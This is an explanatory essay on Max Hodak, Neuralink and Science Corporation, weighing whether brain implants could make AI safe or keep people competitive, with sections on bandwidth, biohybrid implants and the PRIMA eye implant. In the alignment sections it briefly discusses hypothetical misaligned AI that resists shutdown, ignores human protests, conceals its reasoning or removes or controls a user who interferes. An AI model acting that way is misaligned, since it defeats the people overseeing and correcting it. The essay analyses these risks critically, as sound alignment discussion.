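# Max Hodak and the Case Against Merging with AI Through Brain Implants

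## What the merger thesis claims and how Hodak is connected to it

The merger thesis is the claim that connecting human brains to artificial intelligence (AI) will keep people safe from it or competitive with it. Elon Musk gave this as his reason for starting Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related argument in 2017. Max Hodak, a biomedical engineer, co-founded Neuralink with Musk and now runs Science Corporation, a medical technology company with its own implants. He accepts part of the thesis but defends brain implants mainly for other reasons. Hodak and the alignment researchers who criticise the thesis do not appear to have answered one another directly, so any comparison of their views has to rely on separate statements.

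### Brain implants and alignment

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, sends signals into it, or does both. Cochlear implants, which give deaf people some hearing, send signals in. The implants that draw the most attention today, called motor decoders, read activity in the brain's movement areas and turn it into cursor movements, typing or speech.

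Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot then sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons, and the implant sends these signals wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking about where it should go. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, used a brain implant for speech every day for two years without researchers present.

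Alignment is a separate field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, because people might have no way to stop such a system if it pursued a goal nobody intended. Alignment researchers mostly work on the AI itself, through training and checks on its behaviour, while advocates of merging want to change how it relates to people. They reason that if an AI were part of a person, its goals would be less likely to diverge from that person's.

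### The safety form and the competitive form

People who favour merging with AI tend to treat two claims as one. The safety claim is that AI will not turn against people if it is part of them. The competitive claim is that people who enhance themselves with AI will keep up with it, while everyone else falls behind.

Either could be true without the other. If an implant let a programmer work as fast as the best AI agents and she kept her job, the competitive form would hold for her. But an AI system with no link to her or anyone else could still pursue a goal that harms her. Her implant might even add to the danger. Fortune (2022) pointed out that Musk wants a two-way link, which superintelligent machines could use to control people as easily as people could use it to control the machines.

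If every powerful AI were bound so tightly to its user that it never acted against human beings, the safety form of the merger thesis would hold. The user's brain might still contribute almost nothing, because the AI would do the thinking while the user mostly waited for it. An employer who could use an AI alone would have little reason to pay for the human too.

The two forms also call for different evidence. Researchers could test the competitive form by comparing what people with implants achieve with what people without them and AI alone achieve. This comparison wouldn't settle the safety form, which depends on what the AI is trying to do. A single person can gain a competitive edge from an implant, but safety requires every powerful AI to be either part of the merger or harmless for some other reason.

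Musk himself has made the competitive argument without the safety argument. Fortune quoted him as saying, "Even in a benign A.I. scenario, we will be left behind." He added that a brain interface would let people go along for the ride. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument before Neuralink existed, predicting in an interview with Qualcomm (2012) that by 2045 change would be too fast for people to follow unless they enhanced their own intelligence with AI.

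### Musk's argument from the slow connection

*Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, which Tim Urban published on his blog Wait But Why in 2017, gives the fullest early statement of Musk's case. Urban had interviewed Musk and the Neuralink team. Musk told Urban that AI would obviously surpass human intelligence by a lot, and that a small group might then monopolise it or the AI might go rogue. He said he had tried to raise the alarm, saw no effect, and concluded that he would have to help develop AI in a good way.

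Musk's argument for implants starts from bandwidth, the number of bits of information a link carries per second. People send information to their devices very slowly, for example by typing on a phone with two thumbs. Musk said that with so slow a link, people and AI would be weakly integrated, and the AI would carry on by itself because people are too slow to talk to. He argued that the more separate the AI is, the more it is "other" and the more likely it is to turn on people. In his view, a much faster link would bring the two close enough together that the AI was no longer "other".

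Musk explained this closeness by analogy with the brain. The limbic system handles drives and emotions such as hunger and fear, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does most of what people call thinking. People still say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Musk expects AI to become a "tertiary layer" on top of those two, so that a person whose AI solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves. Urban, who was sympathetic, admitted that he could only grasp this idea for moments at a time before he went back to picturing an outside system whose voice he could hear in his head.

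Urban's difficulty affects the whole safety form of the merger thesis. A person can exchange information very quickly with a separate agent that has its own aims. Musk treats communication speed as the key factor in whether the AI becomes part of the person, but the analogy with the limbic system does not establish that. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and both benefit from its survival.

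Musk also makes a political argument that does not rest on this point. He wanted "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" to make decisions about the future collectively, and he had helped found OpenAI in the hope of keeping AI power out of a few hands. He told Urban that if everyone comes from Superman's home planet, nobody has a Superman problem. Spreading power widely could offer some protection even if each AI still felt separate to its user, but it would require a very large number of fairly evenly matched users.

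Musk raised the competitive form in the same conversation, saying that people would either be useless, like a pet or a house cat, or find some way to merge with AI. He added that the house cat's life would be a good outcome. A well-kept cat is safe but has no say in how the household runs, so the comparison illustrates safety without competitiveness.

Musk also did not want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged interface, and he guessed that Neuralink was 8 to 10 years from a device that people with no disability could use. Urban asked whether a faster link would be enough, since computers would still think so much faster than people. Musk conceded that it would not solve every problem, but he called it "directionally correct" and asked what other direction anyone would choose.

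### Altman's argument from conflict

Altman reached a similar conclusion the same year with a different argument. In *The Merge*, a short blog post, he argued that merging had already begun and would be gradual. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, and social media feeds determine how they feel, while the people who build the algorithms in turn improve them.

Altman wanted the process to succeed because he thought two species would fight if both wanted to be dominant and only one could be. He therefore argued that people and AI should form one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He saw the alternative as humanity serving as a "biological bootloader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

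Altman wrote that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming very close friends with a chatbot. Musk, by contrast, fears an AI that stays separate from people and communicates with them slowly through a chat window. A chatbot that truly cares about the well-being of its human friends is already aligned, or close to it, and Altman's post doesn't explain how to build one.

### Who backs the idea now

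Musk still connects implants with AI. In October 2026, the Moroccan news site Akhbarona reported in *ماسك* (2026) his view that Neuralink's chips could become an important way to speed up communication between people and AI systems. Neuralink describes its mission more modestly, as restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and unlocking "human potential tomorrow". Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, repeats this wording on its page *Neuralink*. Neither mission statement mentions AI, but the products are beginning to involve it. In *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, Vladimir Gubailovsky described for the Russian magazine TechInsider how a participant in a Neuralink trial for people who have lost their speech summoned Grok, an AI agent, by thought and gave it a task. The participant, who also phoned his wife with a synthesised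 voice, was using AI as a tool through a medical device.

Altman now has a BCI company too, Merge Labs, which he co-founded in a personal capacity. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was funding the company, saying that BCIs would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Merge Labs says its long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability ...", using molecules instead of electrodes to connect with neurons. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company's first funding was $252 million and that it plans to start with medical trials and reach the general public later.

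Another Merge Labs co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that thinking about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most mental work, had led him to the project. He considers a device that helps people understand and imagine more to be as important as AGI itself, because it would make AGI meaningful to them. His argument is about what people will get out of AI and does not depend on AI becoming less dangerous.

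Other recent supporters lean towards the competitive form. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, explained her move to Conduit, a startup training models to turn brain signals into text without surgery. She expects AI to become an extension of its user rather than a coworker the user desperately tries to keep up with. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which also wants to avoid surgery. In AI policy, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argued that people will find it hard to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

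In 2017, Musk claimed that a separate AI is more likely to turn on people than a merged one. The mission statements of Neuralink and Merge Labs don't include this claim, and neither does OpenAI's explanation of its investment. The companies may still hold this view, but the public case for these devices now rests on medicine, convenience and human ability.

### Hodak's route to Neuralink and Science Corporation

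Hodak began working on BCIs as a student at Duke University, in the laboratory of the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis. The laboratory rarely took undergraduates, but Hodak got in by arranging an independent study through the chemistry department, as he recalled on the startup investor Y Combinator's podcast *How To Build The Future* (2026). The group decoded brain signals in monkeys, and Hodak dates his own work on BCIs to 2008. After college he founded Transcriptic, which let scientists run experiments over the internet in a central robotic laboratory.

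In early 2016 Altman, then president of Y Combinator, emailed Hodak to ask who should run a BCI company that Musk was starting. Hodak first thought of friends at MIT, then about an hour later suggested himself. Musk already had the idea and the name. During the second half of the year, a group whose members changed over time met about once a week to work out what the company should do. Hodak knew several of them from Duke.

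Hodak stepped down as Transcriptic's chief executive in 2017 to join Neuralink. He was Neuralink's president until early 2021, according to Scientific American's *Max Hodak* and Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness*. Core Memory's *Max Hodak Loves Brains* dates the start of Science Corporation to the same year.

Science Corporation's leading product is PRIMA, an implant for people who have lost the light-sensitive cells of the eye. A chip two millimetres across sits under the retina, and the patient wears glasses with a camera and a projector. The projector sends the camera's image to the chip as infrared light, and the chip stimulates the surviving cells above it. More than 40 people had received the implant by March 2026. The company is also developing a biohybrid interface, an experimental implant whose lab-grown neurons grow into the brain and connect it to electronics.

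Hodak's account of why Musk started Neuralink closely matches what Musk told Urban. Speaking to Y Combinator in March 2026, Hodak said that Musk had seen earlier and more clearly than most what was coming in AI, and had concluded that it could not remain separate from humanity. The question, he said, was how to upgrade people so that AI would not leave them behind. This account includes both forms of the merger thesis. According to Hodak, the founders had this motive before they had a specific technical plan, and they settled on thin polymer threads later.

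He was describing Musk's motive, but he also supported the fear behind it. Humans dominate the planet, he said, and keep their closest living relatives in glass boxes to keep them from going extinct. Greater intelligence has historically been dangerous to those with less. The comparison is a reason to worry about superintelligence, but it does not show whether an implant would help. Hodak is fairly optimistic about AI and puts the chance of catastrophe above zero but well below 50%.

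He is also careful about the word "merge". In the transcript *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), an interviewer asked him in December 2025 whether people would one day merge with AI, and he said yes, but added that one has to be specific about what that means. He is interested in how a brain produces a single conscious experience, and whether a machine could share in it. On the popular idea that BCIs exist to let people merge with machines, he told Y Combinator that there is "something to that", but that BCIs are more immediately about health and longer life.

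## Would a faster link to the brain make AI safe or keep people competitive?

A faster link would do little to make AI safe unless the connected AI already had acceptable goals. It might give people with implants an advantage over people without them, but an AI working alone could still outperform both. Hodak accepts much of the argument about speed and hopes implants will serve another purpose.

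### Why a link does not set the AI's goals

The safety objection starts from the idea that ability and goals are separate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a self-driving car. A passenger can give it any address, and improving its driving will not make it refuse certain destinations.

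Russell treats merging as the extreme case of a human-machine team. He writes that a team fails if its members' objectives conflict, so proposing a team shows why alignment matters but doesn't achieve it. An implant that carried a million bits per second could give the AI far more information about its user, but the AI's goals would still come from how its makers designed and trained it.

The AI's design also determines what it does with the extra information. Russell describes a machine that is certain it has the right objective. People could jump up and down and scream that it was about to destroy the world, and it would carry on, because nothing they said would be relevant to that objective. An implant would deliver their protests faster and in more detail, but the machine would still carry on. Russell wants designers to build machines that start out unsure of what people want and treat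 human behaviour as evidence about it. Such a machine could learn a lot from a fast link, but designers would first have to do the difficult work of building it that way.

The pseudonymous blogger niplav, who disclaims expertise in both neuroscience and alignment, examined the merger thesis more directly in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. Niplav found that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its internal workings and analyse its behaviour. If none of this makes the AI safe, doing it faster won't make it much safer. The speedup is also a fixed multiple, so if an implant makes a supervisor twice as fast, an AI that becomes twice as fast cancels out the gain.

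A link could even give a misaligned AI a reason to act against its user. According to niplav, a user who can change the AI's plans through the implant is an obstacle to its goal, so the AI has an incentive to remove them. The AI could also use a two-way implant to control the user, as Fortune warned. As niplav acknowledges, niplav's argument assumes an AI that pursues its goal as far as it can. A less single-minded AI might tolerate interference, but then the user's protection would come mostly from the AI's design rather than the implant.

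Musk argues that merging would leave no separate AI to worry about. In a 2016 interview, quoted by the philosopher Robert Long in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021), he said that widespread merging would solve the control problem "because we are the AI collectively". Merging would work if people's goals governed the AI's. Musk's limbic-system analogy doesn't show that they would, niplav argues, because the limbic system is not a more intelligent system than the cortex, with different goals. A superintelligence joined to a person might be more intelligent than that person and have different goals.

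Russell also doubts that merging is worth aiming for. He thinks implants that add memory or connect brains to computers may well be possible, because the brain adapts readily to new devices. But if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". This is a reason to fix the AI instead, even if the surgery worked.

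### How brain data could help align AI

The best reply to the safety objection abandons merging and treats the implant as a tool for alignment research. Long separates three uses of BCIs that people often conflate: enhancement, which would make people more intelligent; merging, which would join them to AI; and "alignment aid," which would use brain data to improve existing methods for aligning AI. He reports that merging seems to be quite unpopular as a strategy among AI safety researchers, and he concentrates on alignment aid, drawing on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

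Some alignment methods rely on people approving or rejecting what an AI produces, but a yes or no carries very little information. A BCI might also pick up how the person reacted, for example whether an answer they approved still made them uneasy. Developers could also train a model on brain recordings along with the sentences a person produced, in the hope that it would learn to think about the sentences as a person does, instead of producing the same words through a process unlike human thought. Both ideas need only a device that reads from the brain, so the AI would gain no new way to act on its user, although it might learn about human psychology more quickly.

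Long considers it an open question whether the extra data would be worth the effort. Researchers would first have to match brain signals to actual feelings, and asking people to rate answers from one to ten might work about as well. Hubinger proposed estimating how much meaningful data a person wearing a BCI produces in 30 minutes, compared with someone just typing. niplav argues that the brain probably does not store people's final values separately from their habits and intermediate aims, at least not in a form an AI could use.

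Faster feedback might also help people supervise AI. A person connected to an AI might be able to follow its reasoning in real time, niplav suggests, and notice if it tried to conceal something. This would be valuable while the AI reasons at roughly human speed, but the supervisor could not keep up with a much faster AI, even with an implant.

Sixteen researchers and specialists compared proposals for using brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in AI alignment at a two-hour workshop. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that they sorted the proposals into six groups, which included extracting human knowledge from brain data and using brain signals as a reward when training AI. They generally expected the approaches that could help alignment most to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. The exception was "cyborgism", which interleaves human and AI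 thinking and is the closest of the six to the merger thesis. The participants thought it would be slow and difficult to develop and would not help alignment much even if it succeeded. Quick rankings by a small group are weak evidence about the technology, but these came from people who were looking for ways that BCIs could help.

Any of these uses could speed up AI development as well as alignment. niplav sees no reason why alignment researchers would get better access to implants than the people building more powerful AI. If implants made both groups smarter by the same amount, neither would gain an advantage. After collecting the arguments, niplav still raised their estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but admitted not having thought much about the number.

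### How much information a person can use

Even with a faster link, the brain's own speed would limit people's ability to compete with AI. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second. They divided the information in a person's actions by the time the actions took. For example, a fast typist hits about 10 keys per second. English text carries only about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to predict from the preceding text, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Other demanding tasks, such as memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, gave similar results.

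Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the estimate in a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), arguing that it leaves out the fast and largely unconscious processing that controls the body, for example when someone walks over rough ground while talking. Their objection matters for an implant that moves a robotic arm, but less for understanding what an AI has written, because that is the kind of deliberate work that Zheng and Meister measured.

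Figures for bits per second also depend on how people count. On the podcast Moonshots (2025), Hodak said that speech carries about 40 bits per second in many languages. At one bit per character and five characters per word, that would be eight words per second, far faster than people normally talk, so the 40-bit figure must be based on more than one bit per character. By Zheng and Meister's count, someone speaking at 150 words a minute conveys about 12.5 bits per second, close to their estimate for typing.

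Suppose an AI sends its user a 100,000-word report. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the report contains 500,000 bits. An implant carrying one million bits per second would deliver it in half a second. A person who absorbs 10 bits per second would need 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. That pace is 120 words a minute, and many people read about twice as fast, so seven hours may be a fairer estimate. Either way, making the implant ten times faster would save less than half a second.

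Bostrom made a similar argument about the eye. The retina can already transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain has a large area devoted to interpreting them. He argued that sending in more data would do little to speed up thinking unless the rest of the brain improved too. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of this part of *Superintelligence*, lists his other reasons for doubting that implants will produce superintelligence. The surgery carries substantial health risks, and an implant would have to compete with senses that already work very well.

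Bostrom further argued that a real upgrade would have to replace almost the whole brain, since almost all of it helps make sense of incoming data. Anyone who could build such a replacement would already have human-level AI and could run it on an ordinary computer without operating on anybody. Bostrom was asking whether implants could make people superintelligent, and niplav notes that his chapter does not discuss whether the result would be aligned. His argument therefore weakens the claim that a faster link would keep people competitive, but has little bearing on whether it would make AI safe.

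### Why the human could become the slow part

When a person works with a weak AI, the AI usually limits what they can do together. niplav argues that the person becomes the limit once the AI is better than people at most parts of the job. People think more slowly, and the AI may come to use concepts so unfamiliar that it has to translate them for the person. If the AI in the example must wait for its user to read the report before it continues, it falls at least seven hours behind a rival AI that has no user.

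A team can avoid much of this delay by asking the person only for the important decisions. A researcher interviewed in Penn Today's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* imagined an operation in which AI systems handle the anaesthetic and move the scalpel, while the surgeon points to the tumour and tells them to remove it. The researcher did not think running everything through people would work, because people "aren't very good at high bandwidth input/output".

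This division of labour could keep people useful for longer, but it needs very little bandwidth, since the surgeon can give the instruction aloud in a few seconds. An implant would matter more if the surgeon had to guide every movement of the scalpel, but that arrangement is the most likely to slow the AI down. The surgeon's role is also secure only while the AI is worse at deciding what to remove, or while patients and hospitals insist that a person decide.

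### Hodak's case for richer content

Hodak largely agrees with the critics about speed. He told Y Combinator that many people can type at around 20 bits per second while today's motor decoders manage about 10, and he would not have serious brain surgery for that. A year earlier, on Moonshots, he put electrodes placed inside blood vessels at half a bit per second and electrodes that penetrate the cortex at five to seven. He also cited evidence that human attention handles about 10 bits per second, and said he does not expect even high-bandwidth BCIs to let people convey their thoughts more quickly.

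Hodak hopes that implants will carry content people cannot now send each other directly, such as an imagined scene or sound. He also talks about adding new cortical areas, which might supply skills, knowledge or memory. The user could still communicate at 40 bits per second but would have more to draw on when choosing what to say.

Added memory might solve the problem of the long report, but only if the implant could put the contents into the user's memory without the user having to work through them. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has predicted something like this. Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* describes his call for a "crash program" on brain technologies, which he thinks could let people pick up new skills and facts without trying. John Horgan, who wrote the article, replied that scientists were nowhere near this because they did not know how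 the brain turns its activity into memories and decisions. Bostrom made the related objection that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format in which to download them.

Hodak's partial answer is that the brain can learn to use a device without anyone first working out the neural code. He told Y Combinator that if an electrode is placed almost anywhere in the cortex and a light flashes whenever the neuron it records fires, a person can learn to control that neuron within a couple of minutes. In some early experiments, researchers chose in advance which neurons would move a cursor in which direction and left the brain to learn the mapping. Hodak also says that the representations inside AI models look a lot like those in the brain, which could make it easier to translate between the two.

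These results make it plausible that people could learn to use an added brain area, but they don't show that an implant could give people knowledge without their having to learn it. The person in Hodak's example gains control of a neuron by practising with feedback, and learning a subject that way could take as long as studying it does now. Bostrom's argument would apply again if the new area did most of the thinking.

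### Hodak on danger and advantage

Hodak takes the danger from AI seriously but thinks catastrophe is less likely than not, a judgement he did not tie to implants. He gave one reason for optimism on Moonshots: agency might remain with humans. He thinks transformers, the design behind today's language models, explain the cortex pretty well, but that interesting or dangerous agency requires something more. People run AI systems in loops, he said, but the prompts still come from a human.

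Even if Hodak is right about where the prompts come from, the objection about goals still stands. In Russell's example, a machine asked to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a will to live, because it can't fetch the coffee when it is off. A human supplied the goal, and the danger comes from how the machine pursues it. Hodak's suggestion also doesn't depend on implants, because if prompting keeps agency with people, typing a prompt should work as well as thinking it.

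Hodak also told Y Combinator that intelligence will become widely available to people with the agency to use it. Like Musk's plan to spread AI power widely, this would not change any AI system's goals, and it would also give access to people with harmful aims.

Hodak's clearest support for the argument that a faster link would keep people competitive is his remark on Moonshots that people who take part in these technologies will have "a huge advantage", which he said societies need to think about. He seems to mean an advantage over other people, not over AI. He doesn't expect healthy 30-year-olds to get implants soon. The first users will be severely disabled patients, and he thinks demand will start to change when a patient gains an ability that healthy people envy. People might then feel pressure to get an implant because their colleagues had one.

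## Can brain implants be scaled up in time?

Brain implants probably can't be scaled up in time, if Hodak's own dates are right. He expects implants made with living neurons to reach the patients who need them by 2035 and to become common by the late 2040s, but he also says that AI prevents him from seeing past 2030 to 2035. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, and he wants to connect to millions of neurons. The method he hopes will make this possible has so far carried simple signals in mice.

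### Why wires scale badly

An electrode has to sit close to a neuron to pick up its signals, and putting it there damages tissue. The brain has no spare room, so even a very thin, flexible thread destroys thousands of cells. On the Moonshots Podcast, Hodak said people are used to cartoons of neurons floating in space, with room to slip a wire between them. He gave the example of losing 50,000 cells to record from 500 neurons, which could be worthwhile for someone with a serious spinal cord injury. Science Corporation's November 2024 article, *Biohybrid neural interfaces*, uses a lower ratio, with 10,000 cells lost to record from 1,000.

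At those ratios, recording from a million neurons would destroy between 10 million and 100 million cells. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so the overall loss would be small, but it would fall on the areas the implant was meant to read. Recording from a billion neurons would destroy 10 to 100 billion cells, which is unworkable. In TechCrunch's *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder*, Hodak says this is why wires cannot scale to "millions or billions of channels", meaning separate lines for recording or stimulating.

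Both ratios are rough, and they come from a company that is developing an alternative to wires. Thinner threads might also do less damage per neuron recorded. But independent researchers Serruya, Harris and colleagues (2017) described a further problem after surgery in *Engineered Axonal Tracts as “Living Electrodes” for Synaptic-Based Modulation of Neural Circuitry*, writing that the body's inflammatory response to implanted electrodes eventually reduces their performance. The man with ALS still spoke through his implant every day for two years, but this problem is a bigger obstacle for an implant that would need far more wires and have to last for decades.

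Progress with wires has also been slow. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, going from 1,000 neurons to a million would take about ten doublings, or 70 years. Starting from Neuralink's first human implant in 2024, implants would reach a million neurons around 2094.

Electrode counts in human implants have grown at roughly this rate. BrainGate, an earlier research implant, had about 100 electrodes when its first user received it in 2004. Neuralink's implant had about 1,000 twenty years later, or one doubling every six years. To reach a million by 2035, the number would have to double about every 13 months.

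A new method could break the trend. Researchers can already modify neurons to glow when active or fire when light hits them, so they don't need a wire beside each one. Hodak told Moonshots that this is not viable for many uses in adults, because it means permanently altering neurons throughout the brain with viruses that spread unevenly. Science Corporation wants to add new neurons to the brain and alter only those.

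### How the biohybrid interface would work

The company plans to grow neurons from stem cells. Its engineers edit the cells' genes so that the neurons respond to light and the patient's immune system doesn't recognise them as foreign. Hodak expects these to be by far the most heavily edited cells anyone has put into a human. Cells made separately for each patient could also avoid rejection, but he said that would take more than a year per person and cost far too much.

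The engineers then load the neurons into a device that sits on the surface of the brain. TechCrunch compares the mouse version to a tiny waffle, with neurons in the wells. The cell bodies stay in the device, while their axons, the fibres that send signals, and dendrites, the fibres that receive them, grow down into the cortex. These fibres connect to cells already in the brain through synapses, the junctions neurons normally use to communicate.

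Hodak told Moonshots that in mice the fibres at first connect almost everywhere. After four to six weeks, some retract, depending on how active the connections are. He thinks the signals passing through the device could therefore shape its wiring, so engineers would not have to plan each connection. The fibres also grow around blood vessels, which a wire can cut.

Science Corporation's *Biohybrid* shows a design in which each neuron in the device sits between a microscopic light and an electrode. The device sends a signal by using the light to make the neuron fire, and the neuron passes the signal into the brain. It reads a signal by using the electrode to detect when cells in the brain have made the neuron fire. Hodak said that sending with light and reading with electricity keeps the two from interfering.

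Hodak thinks a device with 100,000 electrodes would be easy to make. It could hold a million neurons, which would form about a billion synapses. Each added neuron's thousand or so synapses would all carry the same signal, so the device would not have a billion separate channels. It could therefore influence a very large number of brain cells but not address them individually.

The neurons would also carry a kill switch. The immune system can't detect these cells, so the body would have little defence if they started to cause trouble. The patient could then take a vitamin to kill them. This is a sensible precaution, but a patient who had come to depend on the graft for movement or memory would lose that ability along with the cells.

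### What the mouse experiment found

Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues, including Hodak, tested part of this design in *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*. They all worked at Science Corporation. Their implant was a grid five millimetres across with about 118,000 wells, each wide enough for one neuron. They filled 77% of the wells on average, so an implant carried about 90,000 neurons.

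The neurons came from mouse embryos of the same inbred strain, which avoided immune rejection. A virus made them sensitive to light. Three weeks after surgery, 52% of the wells across 13 implants held visibly glowing neurons. Grafts in the brain and spinal cord typically keep fewer than 25% of their cells. The comparison is approximate because the team could not count the neurons in the same implant before and after surgery.

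The team then tested whether a mouse could notice when its added neurons fired. The mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port. A light either shone on the implant or stayed off, and the mouse had to report which by going to the left or right port. It got water for a correct answer.

Five of the nine mice with working implants learned the task within three weeks. So did six of seven mice whose own brain cells the team had made sensitive to light. The successful mice in both groups took nine or ten days on average. None of the eight mice with incomplete implants learned the task. Four of those implants had no neurons, and four had neurons that could not respond to light. This makes it unlikely that the successful mice were just seeing the light or feeling its heat.

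The experiment is good evidence that a graft can pass a signal to the brain, but weak evidence about how much information the device could carry. One light stimulated the whole graft at once, and each mouse only had to tell on from off. In their best sessions, the nine mice averaged 0.25 bits per second, despite the tens of thousands of added neurons.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Mice can detect the firing of a few hundred neurons, so they could have succeeded at the task even if the rest of the graft had connected poorly. Most of the fibres stayed near the surface of the cortex, although a few went deeper. The implant had no electrodes, so the team did not test reading from the brain. Embryonic neurons may also have helped the graft survive, but they are not an option for treating people.

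Neuralink has some evidence that reading signals from grafted neurons can work. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a similar living-neuron design that the company first tried to patent in 2021. Hodak is one of the patent's twelve inventors. Eleven mice learned to move a tone up and down using selected neurons in a graft, which researchers watched through a microscope. As a group, the mice beat chance by the third day of training. Sending information into the brain worked in three of seven mice. Neither company's experiment tested the full device that Hodak describes, with stem-cell neurons, individual lights and electrodes working together.

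### From mice to people

Hodak told Moonshots in 2025 that Science Corporation was training primates and hoped to give them implants within a few months. Primates would be a much better guide to people than mice. But in November 2026, the animal evidence Inside BCI cited for the company's device was still the mouse experiment.

The first human test will leave out the living neurons. Murat Günel, a Science Corp. adviser who chairs neurosurgery at Yale's medical school, plans to place a pea-sized sensor with 520 electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain, according to *Max Hodak’s Science Corp. is preparing to place its first sensor* (April 2026). He would choose patients who already need major brain surgery, such as stroke patients who must have part of the skull removed to relieve swelling. The test could show whether the sensor is safe and records well, but would not test whether added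 neurons survive and connect in a human brain.

The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026) reported that trials could begin in 2027. Günel called that "optimistic". His caution is more telling than an opponent's would be, because he supports the project and considers the biological approach "genius". According to Inside BCI, Hodak told Bloomberg in November 2026 that he hopes to test a living-neuron device in a person within 16 months, by about March 2028.

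Some neuroscientists doubt commercial BCI ventures. TechCrunch names Nicolelis, in whose laboratory Hodak started out, as a public critic but does not give his reasons. Hodak accepts one criticism, that BCI companies aren't doing new neuroscience. He told TechCrunch that researchers have been decoding cursor and robotic-arm movements for 30 years, and that Neuralink's real innovation was a device small and efficient enough to seal under the skin.

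He also admits that the products he has in mind require a lot of knowledge about the brain that scientists don't yet have. Adding more channels would not by itself answer Horgan's objection that scientists don't know how the brain forms memories.

Long-term stability is another unknown. Brown and colleagues saw neurons in the wells months after surgery, but a healthy person who got an implant at 30 might need it to work for 50 years. That person would also take on the risks of surgery without an illness to justify them. Hodak calls these "very serious brain surgeries" and does not expect healthy people to seek them soon. He expects the market to grow mostly because people age, and "many people eventually become patients".

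### What the success of PRIMA shows

Science Corporation has a better record with PRIMA, its implant for the eye. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports a trial in people with advanced macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of vision. The researchers tested each person's sight with and without the PRIMA glasses after 6 and 12 months, and had no separate control group.

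*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, a manuscript on the trial, reports that 32 of the 38 people who enrolled completed the 12-month test, and 26 of those could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. That is 81% of the people tested, or 68% of everyone who enrolled if the six missing people count as failures. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events, most of which occurred in the first two months and cleared up quickly.

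The benefit seems to last. Science Corporation reported in *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* (2026) that 14 of 18 people tested after three years had gained at least 15 letters. Hodak said the implant was working better at month 36 than at month six. But the company had three-year vision results for fewer than half of the original 38 participants, and those who were doing well may have been more likely to come back.

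PRIMA received European approval, covering 30 countries, in July 2026 (Inside BCI, 2026). In November the company raised $400 million at a reported valuation of $3.5 billion. According to *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m* (Dina, 2026), the company planned to use the money to expand PRIMA in Europe, prepare a US launch and spend more on the biohybrid programme.

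This shows that Hodak's company can take an implant through a clinical trial and get it approved. It also gives the company a way to pay for riskier research. Hodak told TechCrunch that at about $200,000 per procedure, 50 patients a month would make Science Corporation profitable. That would bring in about $120 million a year.

PRIMA's success shows much less about implants in the cortex. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* explains that the implant's 378 pixels stimulate surviving cells in the retina. Those cells already connect to a visual system that has interpreted their signals for decades, and a pattern of light on the chip produces a matching pattern in the eye. There is no similar existing pathway for putting a memory or a skill into the brain. PRIMA also sends information only one way and contains no living neurons, so it doesn't test the hardest parts of the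 biohybrid design.

### Comparing the dates

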